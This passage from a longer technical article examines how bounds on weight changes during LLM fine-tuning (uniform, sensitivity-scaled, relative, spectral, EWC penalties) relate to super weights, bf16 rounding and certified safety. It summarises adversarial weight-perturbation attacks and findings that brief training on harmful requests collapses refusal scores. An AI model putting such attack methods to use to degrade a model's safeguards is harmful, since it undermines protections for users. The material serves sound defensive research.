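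Most of the candidates were probably not super weights. The team took the top three or five from every layer, but most known super weights are in one or two layers of a model. It also didn't delete the candidates to see which ones mattered. The curvature test compared weights anywhere in the same matrix, although the theory applies only to weights in the same row, which share s and k. The experiment therefore shows that an apparent outlier is usually no more sensitive to a small change than a random weight, but it doesn't establish how sensitive a confirmed super weight is.

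### What the freezing tests measured

If the optimiser already protects super weights, freezing them should make no difference. Subramanian and colleagues report that it made none, but the super weights in their tests were fixed with or without the freezing. They applied LoRA to the attention matrices and left the down projections, which contain the super weights, unchanged. The freezing applied only to the parts of the LoRA update whose row or column numbers matched those of the selected weights in the down projections.

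OLMo-1B averaged 62.90 percent accuracy both with and without the extra freezing. The two versions gave identical predictions for eight of the ten seeds on OLMo-1B and for all ten on OLMo-7B. Models trained with different parameters frozen would normally disagree on at least a few of 2,376 questions, so the extra freezing may not have taken effect in the runs with identical predictions.

The paper also contrasts the 8.19 percent average change under direct training with 0.15 percent under LoRA. But the LoRA figure comes from matching coordinates in the attention matrices, so it doesn't describe a change in any super weight.

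LoRA on the down projections comes closer to showing what ordinary fine-tuning does to super weights. It could change them along with the other weights in those matrices, and accuracy rose by 8 points. The run used one seed, and the paper doesn't report how much the super weights changed. Still, the result suggests that fine-tuning can update the matrices that contain super weights without making the model collapse, perhaps because a gradient-based method can offset a harmful change in one weight by adjusting others.

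### Updates too small to store

A small update may not change a stored weight at all. In the bf16 format, the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026), a study of robot-control models, states the general rule that rounding always erases an update smaller than 1/512 of the weight and erases some updates of up to 1/256.

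| Weight | Distance to the next bf16 value | Smallest update that registers in bf16 | In fp16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00006 | 0.00003 | 0.000004 |
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.00006 |
| 0.83 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.00024 |

An update of 0.0001 changes a bf16 weight of 0.01 but leaves a weight of 0.83 unchanged. If training keeps only the rounded value, repeating the update a thousand times still has no effect, because each step starts from the same number. A super weight stored this way is practically frozen at common learning rates.

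This can't have happened in the OLMo experiments. The selected weights averaged 0.206, and if they had been stored only in bf16, steps of about 0.0001 would almost never have changed them. They changed by 8 percent on average, so the training must have kept them in a more precise format. It is less clear whether rounding affected the nudge test, because the paper doesn't state the format used, and in bf16 adding 0.0001 to a weight above about 0.05 does nothing.

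### Why reinforcement learning seems to change so few weights

The same rounding affects research on reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that at least 68.5 percent of weights were unchanged after such training, counting two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001.

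A fixed tolerance like this treats large and small weights differently, so Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared public models before and after training with a test equivalent to checking whether the stored bits are identical. Reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, left 0.6 to 18.8 percent unchanged. In Klear-Reasoner-8B, which went through both stages, supervised fine-tuning left 0.6 percent of weights unchanged, and the reinforcement learning that followed left 69.5 percent unchanged.

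In a single step, even fewer weights appear to change. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model in which other teams found critical weights, and compared consecutive versions in several formats. The trainer kept its main copy of the weights in 32 bits and rounded it for generating text:

| Format | Weights that changed in one step |
|---|---|
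| 32-bit main copy | 99.46% |
| fp16 | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 0.61% |
| 8-bit floating point | 0.07% |

Nearly every weight changed, but rounding hid almost all of the changes. Miahi and Belilovsky found the same in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, where about 99 percent of the bf16 weights did not change from one step to the next. They used a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for this kind of training, and rates above about 0.000005 made their runs unstable. The models' median weight was between 0.0098 and 0.0177, so one step was usually far too small to change a weight's bf16 value.

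Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning avoids a model's principal weights, and that rounding only makes this pattern visible. They define principal weights as the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of each matrix. In five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms, the changed weights overlapped more than expected by chance. When the researchers rotated some of the matrices before training, the overlap in those layers fell to chance level.

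Rounding alone could produce much of this pattern. Principal weights tend to be large, and a large weight needs a larger update before its stored value changes. Every run from one model starts with the same weight sizes, so different runs should visibly change many of the same weights. A rotation changes the size at each position, so it would break the overlap. The team also found that a higher learning rate removed most of the sparsity, and cites another study in which most of it disappeared with 32-bit storage.

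The strongest evidence that fine-tuning really favors the non-principal weights comes from runs in which Zhu and colleagues trained only part of the model. Training only the principal half of the weights gave the slowest progress. Training only the non-principal and small weights, about 70 percent of the total, closely matched full training. But if the model computed in bf16, rounding would also have hidden many updates to the principal weights. Comparing the sizes of the changes in the 32-bit copy would help distinguish a real preference from the effect of rounding.

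### When a higher-precision copy helps

When training keeps a 32-bit main copy of the weights, small updates add up in that copy until the rounded bf16 value changes. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a weight of 0.01 that starts exactly on a bf16 value needs about 10 steps in the same direction before it rounds to the next one, and a weight of 0.83 needs about 650. The copy therefore preserves the updates, but their effect on the model's output is delayed unless the model also computes with the 32-bit weights.

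Without such a copy, the model permanently loses the small updates. Singh measured the effect on robot-control models by comparing standard training recipes that store most of the trainable weights in bf16 with versions that keep them all in 32 bits. The table shows the share of simulated object-handling tasks each model completed.

| Model | Learning rate | Mostly bf16, no 32-bit copy | With 32-bit copy |
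|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.0001 | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLA | 0.00001 | 4.3% | 49.3% |
| π0.5 | 0.000025 | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| π0.5 | 0.0000025 | 5.1% | 80.9% |

In SmolVLA runs that stored every trainable weight in bf16, rounding erased 79 to 99 percent of updates at the higher learning rate and at least 96 percent at the lower one. When training kept a 32-bit copy of the weights, at most 0.2 percent of weights stayed unchanged in a step. The gaps at the lower learning rates come from short training runs in which even the better version hadn't finished learning. At SmolVLA's higher learning rate, the gap shrank to 4.2 points when the robot planned its movements more often. Singh didn't test whether a higher learning rate could make up for the lost updates.

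Results for language models are mixed. Singh cites one study in which a 32-bit copy raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy score from 0.143 to 0.187, and another that found bf16 alone adequate for continued pretraining.

Number formats also complicate limits on how far weights can change. Suppose no weight may move more than 0.001 from its released value. The bf16 values closest to 0.83 are 0.004 away, so a weight of that size can't change at all. If the trainer instead applies the limit to a 32-bit copy that starts close to a rounding boundary, a tiny permitted change can shift the deployed bf16 weight by 0.004.

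Stochastic rounding, which Singh mentions as an alternative when there isn't enough memory for a 32-bit copy, has a similar problem. It rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that preserve the average update. An update of 0.0001 to a weight of 0.83 has no effect about 97 percent of the time and otherwise moves the weight by 0.004. A developer who wants the deployed model to stay within the limit therefore has to check the weights after rounding.

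Rounding in bf16 protects a large super weight from small updates, but not the other weights in its column. In the Llama-2-7B column that Ren and colleagues examined, the other weights should be close to zero, so an update of 0.0001 changes them even when rounding erases it in the super weight. They share the super weight's input, so the update shifts their outputs as much as the erased update would have shifted the super weight's output.

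## What a uniform limit on weight changes guarantees

A developer can enforce a uniform limit with a simple program that compares every weight with the reference copy after each update and clips any weight that has moved by more than ε. The developer needs to log only one number per update, the largest change to any weight. An auditor who has the reference copy and the updated weights can check that number without knowing the training data or the learning algorithm. The developer also doesn't need to estimate which weights are sensitive or update that estimate as the model changes.

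But the limit restricts the model's behaviour only indirectly, because the effect of a given ε depends on the inputs and on whether the changes add up or cancel.

### Worst and typical changes in one linear unit

If every weight wⱼ of a linear unit changes by δⱼ and the inputs xⱼ stay the same, the output changes by Σ δⱼxⱼ. When no δⱼ may exceed ε in size, this sum is largest if every weight moves by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its input:

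worst case = ε · Σ|xⱼ|

If each weight instead moves up or down by ε at random, independently of the others, many of the terms cancel. The average change is zero, and because the variances of the terms add up, the typical size of the change (its standard deviation) is

typical case = ε · √(Σxⱼ²)

The sum in the first formula is the 1-norm of the inputs, and the root in the second is their 2-norm, or length. The worst case is √n times the typical case when all n inputs are equal in size, but the two cases are nearly equal when one input dominates, because the others are too small to cancel much of its effect.

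Suppose a unit has 999 inputs of size 1 and one input of size 1,000:

| Weights that may change | Worst case | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 1,999ε | about 1,000ε |
| Only the weight on the large input | 1,000ε | 1,000ε |
| Only the other 999 | 999ε | about 32ε |

The weight on the large input accounts for half of the worst-case change and 99.9 percent of the variance in the typical case. Freezing it cuts the typical change by a factor of about 32 but only halves the worst case. Outliers therefore account for most of the effect of random weight changes, but small, coordinated changes to many other weights can together do about as much harm as changes to the outliers.

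Even partial coordination can produce a large shift. If 55 percent of the 999 ordinary weights move in the harmful direction and 45 percent in the opposite direction, the output shifts by about 100ε, three times the typical random change. If 75 percent move in the harmful direction, it shifts by about 500ε.

A limit on overall distance would instead favour moving some weights more than others. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derived the shortest change to one layer's weights that produces a chosen output. For a single linear unit and a single input vector, this change moves each weight in proportion to its input. To raise the output in the example by 1, the weight on the large input moves by 0.001 and the others by only 0.000001 each. Under a uniform limit, the smallest ε that allows the same increase is about 0.0005, with all 1,000 weights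 moving by that amount.

### From the output to the loss

The same reasoning applies to the loss of a whole model. For small changes, the gradient takes the place of the inputs, with one entry gᵢ for each weight:

worst case ≈ ε · Σ|gᵢ|

typical case ≈ ε · √(Σgᵢ²)

In a model with seven billion weights, the first can be up to about 84,000 times the second. The ratio reaches that value only if all the gradients have the same size.

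The second-order term is ½ Σ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ, where H is the Hessian. With independent random signs, the cross terms average to zero, which leaves

average second-order rise = ½ · ε² · Σhᵢ

where hᵢ is each weight's own curvature. In the worst case, the cross terms count too, and the rise can reach at most ½ · ε² · Σ|Hᵢⱼ|. Suppose 1,000 weights each have a curvature of 1, and every pair has a cross term of 0.01. Random changes raise the loss by 500ε² on average, but moving all the weights in the same direction raises it by 5,495ε². The small cross terms cause most of that rise because there are nearly a million of them.

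Halving ε halves the first-order term and cuts the second-order term to a quarter. Near a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is close to zero, the second-order term matters most.

An online update can come close to the worst case by design. On its first step, Adam moves every weight by about the same amount against the sign of its gradient. To first order, no other update within the same uniform limit lowers the loss on the current text as much. If g is the gradient on that text and g′ the gradient on some other text, the loss on the other text changes by about

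−ε · Σ sign(gᵢ) · gᵢ′

If the signs of the two gradients are unrelated, most of the terms cancel and the change is close to the typical case. If the signs mostly agree, the update helps with both texts. If they mostly disagree, the damage to the other text approaches the worst case. The damage from a learning step therefore depends on how the new text relates to what the model already does well, not only on ε.

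Tsai and colleagues used nearly the same step to attack networks that recognise handwritten digits. Their attack moves every weight a small distance in the direction that raises the loss, clips any weight that has moved more than ε from its original value, and repeats this up to 200 times. Apart from the direction, a sign-based learning algorithm would behave the same way under a uniform limit on total change. The attack easily damaged networks trained in the ordinary way. Training with a penalty based on the worst-case formulas, plus a penalty on large weights, roughly doubled a combined score of accuracy across the tested values of ε.

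### What normalisation does to the estimate

A unit that reads the residual stream through RMSNorm can't receive an input vector of length 1,000 like the one in the example. Leaving aside the learned gains, normalisation gives every vector of n numbers a length of √n, or about 32 for 1,000 numbers:

| Inputs after normalisation | Worst case | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 inputs of equal size | 1,000ε | 32ε |
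| One input 1,000 times as large as each of the others | 63ε | 32ε |
| The same, with the weight on the large input frozen | 32ε | 1ε |

The typical change is 32ε with or without the outlier, but with the outlier most of it comes from one weight. The worst case is much lower with the outlier, because normalisation shrinks all the other inputs. The same effect occurs for the first token in Llama 2 7B, which has two massive activations. For a unit that takes this token's normalised vector as input, the worst case is about 100ε, compared with 4,096ε for a vector with 4,096 equal entries.

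The original example better describes the down projection, which in most models has no such protection because its inputs come straight from the gating step. Its output then enters the residual stream, where the next normalisation step divides any change by the root mean square (RMS) of the token's vector. At the first token of Llama 2 7B, the RMS is about 46, so a change of 1 shrinks to about 0.02. At a token with an RMS of 0.3, the same change grows to about 3. A bound that holds for every token must be based on the smallest possible RMS, so it greatly overestimates the effect on tokens with massive activations.

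### Certificates and why they become loose

A certificate is a proof that a prediction stays the same for every permitted change to the weights. Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, computed certificates for image classifiers under exactly this kind of limit, in which every weight of a layer may move by up to ε. Their networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and have no normalisation. No known efficient method finds the largest safe ε exactly, so theirs finds a smaller value that is provably safe:

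1. Calculate the range of possible outputs for each unit in the changed layer, which extends ε times the 1-norm of the inputs in either direction.
2. Wherever that range includes zero, enclose the ReLU function between two straight lines.
3. Carry these lines through the remaining layers to find the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class.
4. Search for the largest ε at which the correct class still wins.

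The straight lines allow some outputs that the real network could never produce, and every further layer adds to this error. Weng and colleagues compared their certificates with an attack that changes the weights of one layer to make the network misclassify chosen images. These are the results for a ten-layer network trained on handwritten digits:

| Layer changed | Certified ε | Largest weight change in the attack | Ratio |
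|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (last) | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 9 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | about 170 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | about 1,800 |
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 21,000 |

Both columns have smaller values for earlier layers, so Weng and colleagues conclude that these layers are more vulnerable. But from layer 10 to layer 7, the change needed for the attack fell by only about 40 percent, while the certified value fell more than 4,000-fold. Most of the fall in the certified value probably comes from the approximation. The true limit lies between the two columns, which are very far apart for layer 7.

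Tsai and colleagues give formulas that show how the bounds grow. They bound the change in the margin, which is the lead of one class's score over another's. If only the last layer changes, the margin can fall by at most 2ε times the 1-norm of the layer's inputs, because the weights for the two classes can move in opposite directions. For an earlier layer, the bound is

ε · (1-norm of the layer's inputs) · (product of the largest row sums of the layers in between) · (1-norm of the difference between the two classes' final weights)

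A row sum is the sum of the absolute weights in one row of a matrix. If each row has 4,096 weights of size 0.01, its sum is about 41, so the matrix multiplies the bound by 41. Ten such matrices in sequence multiply it by about 10¹⁶. Independent random errors would mostly cancel, so each matrix would typically shrink them to about 0.64 of their size.

The product overstates even the true worst case because it is calculated as if the errors entering a matrix match the signs of the weights in every row at once, which is impossible when the rows have different sign patterns. If every layer can change, the formula sums the bounds for all layers, and each layer's inputs may already have grown because of changes in earlier layers. Tsai and colleagues note that the error grows rapidly through the layers, so only small changes are practical.

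Evans and Tanner also trained a ten-layer linear network and measured how far its weights had to move before it misclassified one chosen point. The total distance became shorter as they allowed more layers to change. Testing each layer separately can therefore overestimate how much change the whole network can tolerate.

For general architectures, Evans and Tanner use a bound based on the network's steepest response L to a change in its weights. A prediction can change only if the weights move a total distance of at least

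margin / (√2 · L)

They tested the formula by pruning ResNet18, an image classifier. For one image, the margin was 2.55 and L was about 564, so the formula guarantees that the prediction will not change if the total movement of the weights is below 0.0032. Pruning 10 percent of the weights kept the movement below that limit. The prediction did not change until 17 percent were pruned, which moved the weights by 0.091, almost 30 times the guaranteed distance.

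ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, and if each moves by ε, the total distance is about 3,300ε. For a uniform limit to guarantee this one prediction, ε would therefore have to be about one millionth. That value is not strictly proven, because Evans and Tanner estimated L from the slope at particular weights, and the slope could be steeper elsewhere in the permitted region.

### Estimates for transformers

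A bound of the same kind is possible for a transformer because its normalised vectors have a limited length. *FragileFlow* (2026) outlines one that multiplies the effect of a weight change from layer to layer, and describes the result as conservative. At each matrix, the output changes by at most the strength of the weight change times the length of the input. Strength here means the largest ratio of output length to input length that the weight change can produce. For a down projection in Llama-7B, with 4,096 × 11,008 weights, changing every weight by ε can have a strength of about 6,700ε if the changes are coordinated, but only about 170ε if their signs are random.

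*FragileFlow* applies the bound to random noise, but the calculation loses most of the benefit of the noise being random. If every weight in a seven-billion-weight model receives independent noise with a standard deviation of σ, the total length of the noise is about 84,000σ, and the bound allows for all of that length to point in the most harmful direction. *FragileFlow* suggests using the model's derivatives near its current weights instead.

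Evans and Tanner used a derivative-based estimate to see how far they could compress Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model, with low-rank compression before its outputs changed on their test samples. The estimate gave a limit of about 1,900, down from a rank of 2,560, while their more cautious general bound gave a limit of about 2,100. The two limits are surprisingly close, but Evans and Tanner describe the derivative-based estimate as a tool for sensitivity analysis, not a formal certificate. They also found that later layers of Phi-2 were more sensitive than earlier ones, the reverse of what Weng and colleagues concluded for their small networks. Neither ranking would necessarily reveal a single critical weight.

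### Random noise and harmful directions in larger models

Experiments on larger language models show how much the typical case can differ from the worst case. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to all the weights of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then tested general knowledge, mathematics, programming and the refusal of harmful requests. Scores stayed almost constant up to a certain amount of noise and then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99 percent confidence that over 90 percent of random directions left the safety score unchanged at a noise level of σ = 0.01. This is a large amount of noise, since the median weight in comparable models has a magnitude between 0.01 and 0.02. The safe range was narrower for programming.

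A model can change while its score stays constant. Within the safe range, the models often phrased their answers differently but still got the final answer right. When Chen and colleagues used tests based on probabilities, performance changed smoothly, without a flat region. Their results are therefore good evidence about what a model can still do, but weaker evidence about its loss.

A search for the most harmful direction of the same total length as the noise made every ability collapse at the smallest distance tested. This shows that the models are fragile under a limit on total distance, but it doesn't directly test a uniform limit. Noise with σ = 0.001 in a model with eight billion weights has a total length of about 89. A search that limits only this length could in principle move a single weight by 89, which a uniform limit of 0.001 would forbid. Running the element-wise attack from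 Tsai and colleagues on a large language model would test a uniform limit more directly.

Fine-tuning usually fell between the two extremes. Chen and colleagues took the weight changes from three kinds of fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B and scaled them to the same length as the noise. The developer's own further training, on data like the original, behaved much like random noise. Training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that differs more from the original data, narrowed the safe range. Ten steps of training on harmful requests gave a direction along which the safety score collapsed quickly while the other abilities survived. Two updates of the same size can therefore have very different effects on the same model.

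Training can also widen the safe range. When Chen and colleagues added noise to the weights of a small GPT-2 model throughout its training, the model later tolerated noise better and lost less of its ability when they fine-tuned it.

### A limit per step allows unlimited drift

All these results concern the total change from a known starting point, and a limit on each step doesn't restrict that total. At 0.0001 per step, a weight of 0.83 needs 8,300 steps in one direction to reach zero. How long this takes depends on how consistently the updates push the same way. These are the times for a model that updates once a minute:

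| Direction of the steps | Steps needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Always towards zero | 8,300 | under 6 days |
| 55 percent towards zero, 45 percent away | about 83,000 | about 8 weeks |
| Random | about 69 million | about 131 years |

The last row gives the number of steps after which a random walk has typically moved by 0.83. Real updates may have a consistent direction if users keep bringing up the same subjects or if training keeps rewarding the same habit.

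The model could fail long before the large weight reaches zero. A weight of 0.01 would reach zero after only 100 steps in one direction, and after 8,300 steps it could be more than 80 times its original size. In the training runs by Subramanian and colleagues, OLMo-1B fell to chance level after its selected weights had moved by only 8 percent on average.

A per-step limit is still useful if the developer tests the model regularly. With a limit of 0.0001, no weight can move by more than 0.01 between tests that are 100 steps apart, so the developer has a chance to notice gradual damage and restore an earlier version. But a guarantee for a long deployment requires a limit on total change. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, enforce such a limit by moving every proposed update back into a region of weights certified in advance.

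A total limit eventually restricts learning, because a weight at the edge of its permitted interval can't move any further in that direction. The developer may then want to make the current model the new reference copy. Each reset lets every weight move by the full limit again, so ten resets with a limit of 0.001 allow each weight to drift up to 0.01 further. If the developer only tests whether each new version is close to the previous one, the model can move arbitrarily far from the original with enough resets.

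### Do super weights refute the rule?

A model can have super weights and still tolerate small changes to all its weights. In experiments, deleting a single super weight could make a model collapse, but deleting a weight of 0.83 changes it by 830 times as much as a total limit of 0.001 allows. The noise experiments changed every weight at once, including any super weights and the columns around them, and the models kept their scores.

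Super weights cause a different problem for the rule. The OLMo training runs suggest that an ε tested only on randomly chosen weights may be far too high for weights with very large inputs. Testing all the weights together avoids this mistake if the tests include changes in harmful directions as well as random ones. The result holds only for the tested file, because rotating a model's weights changes the worst case.

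### How small would ε have to be?

In most transformers, the scores for the next token change continuously with the weights, so for any fixed set of prompts on which the model has a clear preference, a small enough positive ε preserves every preferred token. This continuity can fail in mixture-of-experts models, where a tiny weight change can make the router switch to another expert when two are almost tied. No single ε protects every possible prompt, because two tokens will have nearly equal scores on some prompts.

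Preserving each token is stricter than necessary, so Chen and colleagues derived a guarantee for a model's average score on a benchmark. It applies to a version of the model that adds fresh random noise of size σ to its weights. If that version's score lies between 0 and 1, then after any change of total length D, the new score is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(old score) − D/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. The guarantee holds for any learning algorithm, any data and any direction, including directions that involve super weights.

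The permitted change is extremely small, however. For the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 and an old score of 0.9. To keep the new score at 0.5 or higher, D must then be at most 0.0038. The model has about 7.6 billion weights, so a uniform limit guarantees this only if ε is at most about 0.00000004. A single training step at a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for reinforcement learning, moves a weight by about 70 times that limit.

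The true safe limit may be much larger than the guaranteed ε, because the guarantee also covers changes that no realistic update would make. The same model tolerated random noise of 0.003, about 70,000 times ε, but the available evidence doesn't show where between these two values harmful updates become possible.

Lowering ε also restricts what a model can learn. In the example with 1,000 inputs, no update can shift the output by more than 1,999ε, whether harmful or useful. If ε is 0.00000004, the largest possible shift is about 0.00008. A developer who wants a larger shift has to accept an ε that hasn't been proven safe, or give different weights different limits.

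## Limits that differ from weight to weight

A uniform limit has to be tight enough for the weights the model is most sensitive to, so it restricts every other weight more than necessary. Giving weights different limits leaves more room for learning, but only if the developer knows which weights need tight limits.

### Freezing the most sensitive weights

The simplest approach is to list the sensitive weights and leave them out of every update. This adds almost no computation, but it guarantees only that the listed weights keep their values. Their inputs can still change, and so can how later layers process their outputs.

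Freezing only a super weight would therefore protect little. In Llama 2 7B, the super weight in layer 1 shares its column of the down projection with 4,095 other weights, which all multiply the same intermediate value. That value depends on 4,096 gate weights and 4,096 up weights. A more useful list of weights to freeze would include all 12,288, which is still less than two millionths of the model. Even so, updates to the embeddings or to layer 0 could change the vector that the gate and up weights multiply.

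Freezing a whole column also works with LoRA. Each column of the correction BA comes from one column of A, so keeping the r numbers in that column at zero leaves the matching column of the original matrix unchanged. Freezing a single weight is harder, because every number in A or B affects many entries of the product.

How long a list of important weights stays valid depends on how the developer made it. Yu and colleagues found super weights by the activation spikes they cause, and these weights were still in the same places after instruction tuning. Gradient-based rankings, however, vary with the task. A list can also miss weights that matter only in combination. Datta and colleagues made a model collapse by deleting about 1,500 weights together, and a search that deletes one weight at a time might have found few of them.

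### Limits scaled to sensitivity

A sensitivity-weighted bound gives each weight its own limit. In a linear unit, the developer can equalise the largest effect of every weight by setting

εⱼ = c / |xⱼ|

where xⱼ is the weight's input and c is the most that any one weight may shift the output. The table applies this to a unit with 999 inputs of size 1 and one of size 1,000. It chooses c so that either the worst case or the typical case stays the same as under a uniform limit of ε.

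| Rule | Limit for the 999 ordinary weights | Limit for the weight on the large input | Worst case | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform limit | ε | ε | 1,999ε | 1,000ε |
| Equal effects, same worst case | 2ε | 0.002ε | 1,999ε | 63ε |
| Large-input weight frozen, same worst case | 2ε | 0 | 1,999ε | 63ε |
| Equal effects, same typical case | 32ε | 0.03ε | 31,600ε | 1,000ε |
| Large-input weight frozen, same typical case | 32ε | 0 | 31,600ε | 1,000ε |

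Compared with a uniform limit, ordinary weights can change twice as far for the same worst-case shift in the output, or about 32 times as far for the same typical shift. The larger limit is risky because learning updates are partly coordinated, and coordinated changes could shift the output 16 times as far as the uniform limit allows.

Freezing one weight does as well as scaling here because only one input stands out. In real models, sensitivity varies by degrees. The Fisher information that Ren and colleagues measured in Llama-2-7B gives a rough idea of what scaling could gain. Suppose that all blocks within a group are equally sensitive, and that the limits let each weight contribute equally to the predicted rise in loss from random changes, with the same total rise as before:

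| Blocks, by measured sensitivity | Share of Fisher information | Limit, compared with a uniform one |
|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive 1% | 72% | 0.12 times |
| Next 69% | 26.3% | 1.6 times |
| Least sensitive 30% | 1.7% | 4.2 times |

Freezing the most sensitive 1 percent instead would let all the other weights move 1.9 times as far for the same predicted rise. So freezing a short list of blocks lets most weights in this model move at least as far as a full set of scaled limits would.

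Scaled limits also take memory, since a model with seven billion weights needs seven billion limits. The developer could save most of that memory by using the approximation from Ren and colleagues, which stores only one factor for each row and one for each column of a weight matrix. A down projection in Llama-7B would then require about 15,000 stored numbers instead of 45 million.

Misjudging a weight's sensitivity is more dangerous with scaled limits than with a uniform one, because a weight that looks insensitive gets a large limit. Suppose one of the ordinary weights in the example has a limit of 32ε, and earlier updates raise its input from 1 to 100. Changing the weight within its limit can then shift the output by up to 3,200ε, compared with 100ε under the uniform limit. The developer therefore has to measure sensitivity again as the model changes.

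The choice of test text can cause the same mistake. A weight that matters only for Korean text or a rare programming language may look unimportant when tested on English Wikipedia articles. To guard against this, a developer could set a maximum for every weight's limit, much as Ren and colleagues gave their lowest-ranked blocks a common minimum score.

### Limits relative to a weight's size

A relative bound lets each weight change by at most a fixed fraction ρ of its reference value:

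|δᵢ| ≤ ρ·|wᵢ|

Setting this limit requires only the reference copy, not measurements of sensitivity. If ρ is below 1, no weight can reach zero or change sign. For small changes, the worst-case rise in loss is ρ times the sum of the absolute weight-adjusted gradients, the scores that Datta and colleagues use to rank weights.

Relative limits suit the way computers store weights. Neighbouring bf16 values are between 0.4 and 0.8 percent apart, so a limit of 1 percent always lets a weight move to at least one other value, whereas a uniform limit of 0.001 prevents a weight of 0.83 from changing at all. Relative limits also have the same effect after rescaling. If SmoothQuant multiplies a weight by 35 and divides its input by 35, the permitted change to the weight also grows 35-fold, so its possible effect on the output stays the same. Rotation does change the effect of a relative limit, because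 it mixes large weights with small ones.

The main weakness is that large weights can move the most, and a super weight is often large. With ρ at 1 percent, a super weight of 0.83 can move by 0.0083, about eight times as far as under a uniform limit of 0.001. A weight of 0.01 can move by only 0.0001.

The rule is much stricter for the other weights in the super weight's column, which are usually close to zero. Suppose each of them is 0.005 and the column's input is x. The uniform limit lets the column shift the block's output vector by a length of 0.064x, while the relative limit allows only 0.009x. But nearly all of the shift allowed by the relative limit can fall on the coordinate with the massive activation.

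The relative size of a change can also be a poor guide to harm. In the OLMo-1B training runs by Subramanian and colleagues, a relative limit of 10 percent would have allowed the average change in the run that collapsed but probably blocked many changes in the harmless run.

### Penalties that discourage change

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the limit with a cost. While the model learns a new task, training minimises

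loss on the new task + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the weight's value after earlier training, Fᵢ is its Fisher information on the earlier data and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the slope of the new loss stays at g, the weight comes to rest where the two forces balance:

|θᵢ − θᵢ*| = |g| / (λFᵢ)

A sensitive weight therefore drifts less than an insensitive one. But doubling the gradient doubles the drift, so the penalty sets no fixed limit on how far a weight can move when new data pushes it strongly in one direction.

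In *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022) compared EWC with a penalty that treats every weight alike. They divided sets of small images into five tasks with two classes each, trained a network on one task after another, and then tested it on all five. In the easiest setting, the network has a separate output for each task and is told which one to use. In the second, all tasks share the same two possible answers. In the third, the possible answers are all ten classes. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

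| Images and setting | No penalty | Same penalty for every weight | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, task known | 96.3 | 96.3 | 97.0 |
| Digits, two answers | 64.6 | 72.2 | 76.9 |
| Digits, ten classes | 19.0 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| Clothing, task known | 92.2 | 97.4 | 97.5 |
| Clothing, two answers | 82.8 | 92.7 | 92.1 |
| Clothing, ten classes | 19.9 | 26.9 | 19.9 |

Weighting the penalty by sensitivity clearly helped in one of the six comparisons and clearly hurt in another. These networks have fewer than half a million weights, and their sensitivity may be more even than a large language model's, so the results don't settle whether weighting would help in the larger model.

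### Limits on a whole matrix

A developer can also limit the change to a matrix as a whole, for example by capping the spectral norm of the change, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input vector. A normalised vector of 4,096 numbers has a length of 64 when the gains are 1, so a change with a spectral norm of at most 0.01 shifts the output by at most 0.64. This holds for any token in any text, so the developer doesn't need test data to establish it. However, the guarantee covers only one matrix at a time and doesn't apply to the down projection, whose inputs have no fixed length.

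Rotating a matrix's inputs or outputs does not change the spectral norm of a change to its weights, so the same cap on that norm permits the same behaviour in the original and rotated files. Multiplying the normalisation gains into the matrix before rotating it does change the norm. The same limits on individual weights can permit different behaviour in the two files.

A limit on the spectral norm of an update can still allow a large change to a single weight. If every weight in a Llama-7B down projection moves by 0.001 in a random direction, the change has a spectral norm of about 0.17. A limit that allows this update also allows one that moves a single weight by 0.17, which is about a fifth of a super weight of 0.83. A developer who uses a spectral limit would therefore also need a limit on individual weights.

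A still simpler rule limits the total length of the change to all weights. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, a preprint by a single author, accepts an update only if it stays within a distance

r = m / L

of a tested model, where m is the model's safety margin and L is the most that its behaviour can change per unit of distance. For small neural controllers, the provable radius fell from 0.009 with 84 weights to 0.00003 with 17,408. The radius estimated from sampled changes fell only from 0.063 to 0.024. The proof thus became much looser as the networks grew, from 7 times too cautious to about 770 times, if the estimates are right. Using a separate radius for each group of weights allowed radii up to 37 times larger.

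Scrivens also applied the rule to a LoRA update of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 1.26 million trainable parameters. Whenever the model neared the edge of its permitted region, the procedure tested it again and drew a new region around it. The procedure detected no safety violations in 200 steps, but this doesn't prove the model stayed safe, because L was an estimate. The result also depends on the test, since a stricter set of 50 prompts revealed 20 violations that a simpler check had missed.

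### Proving that a region is safe

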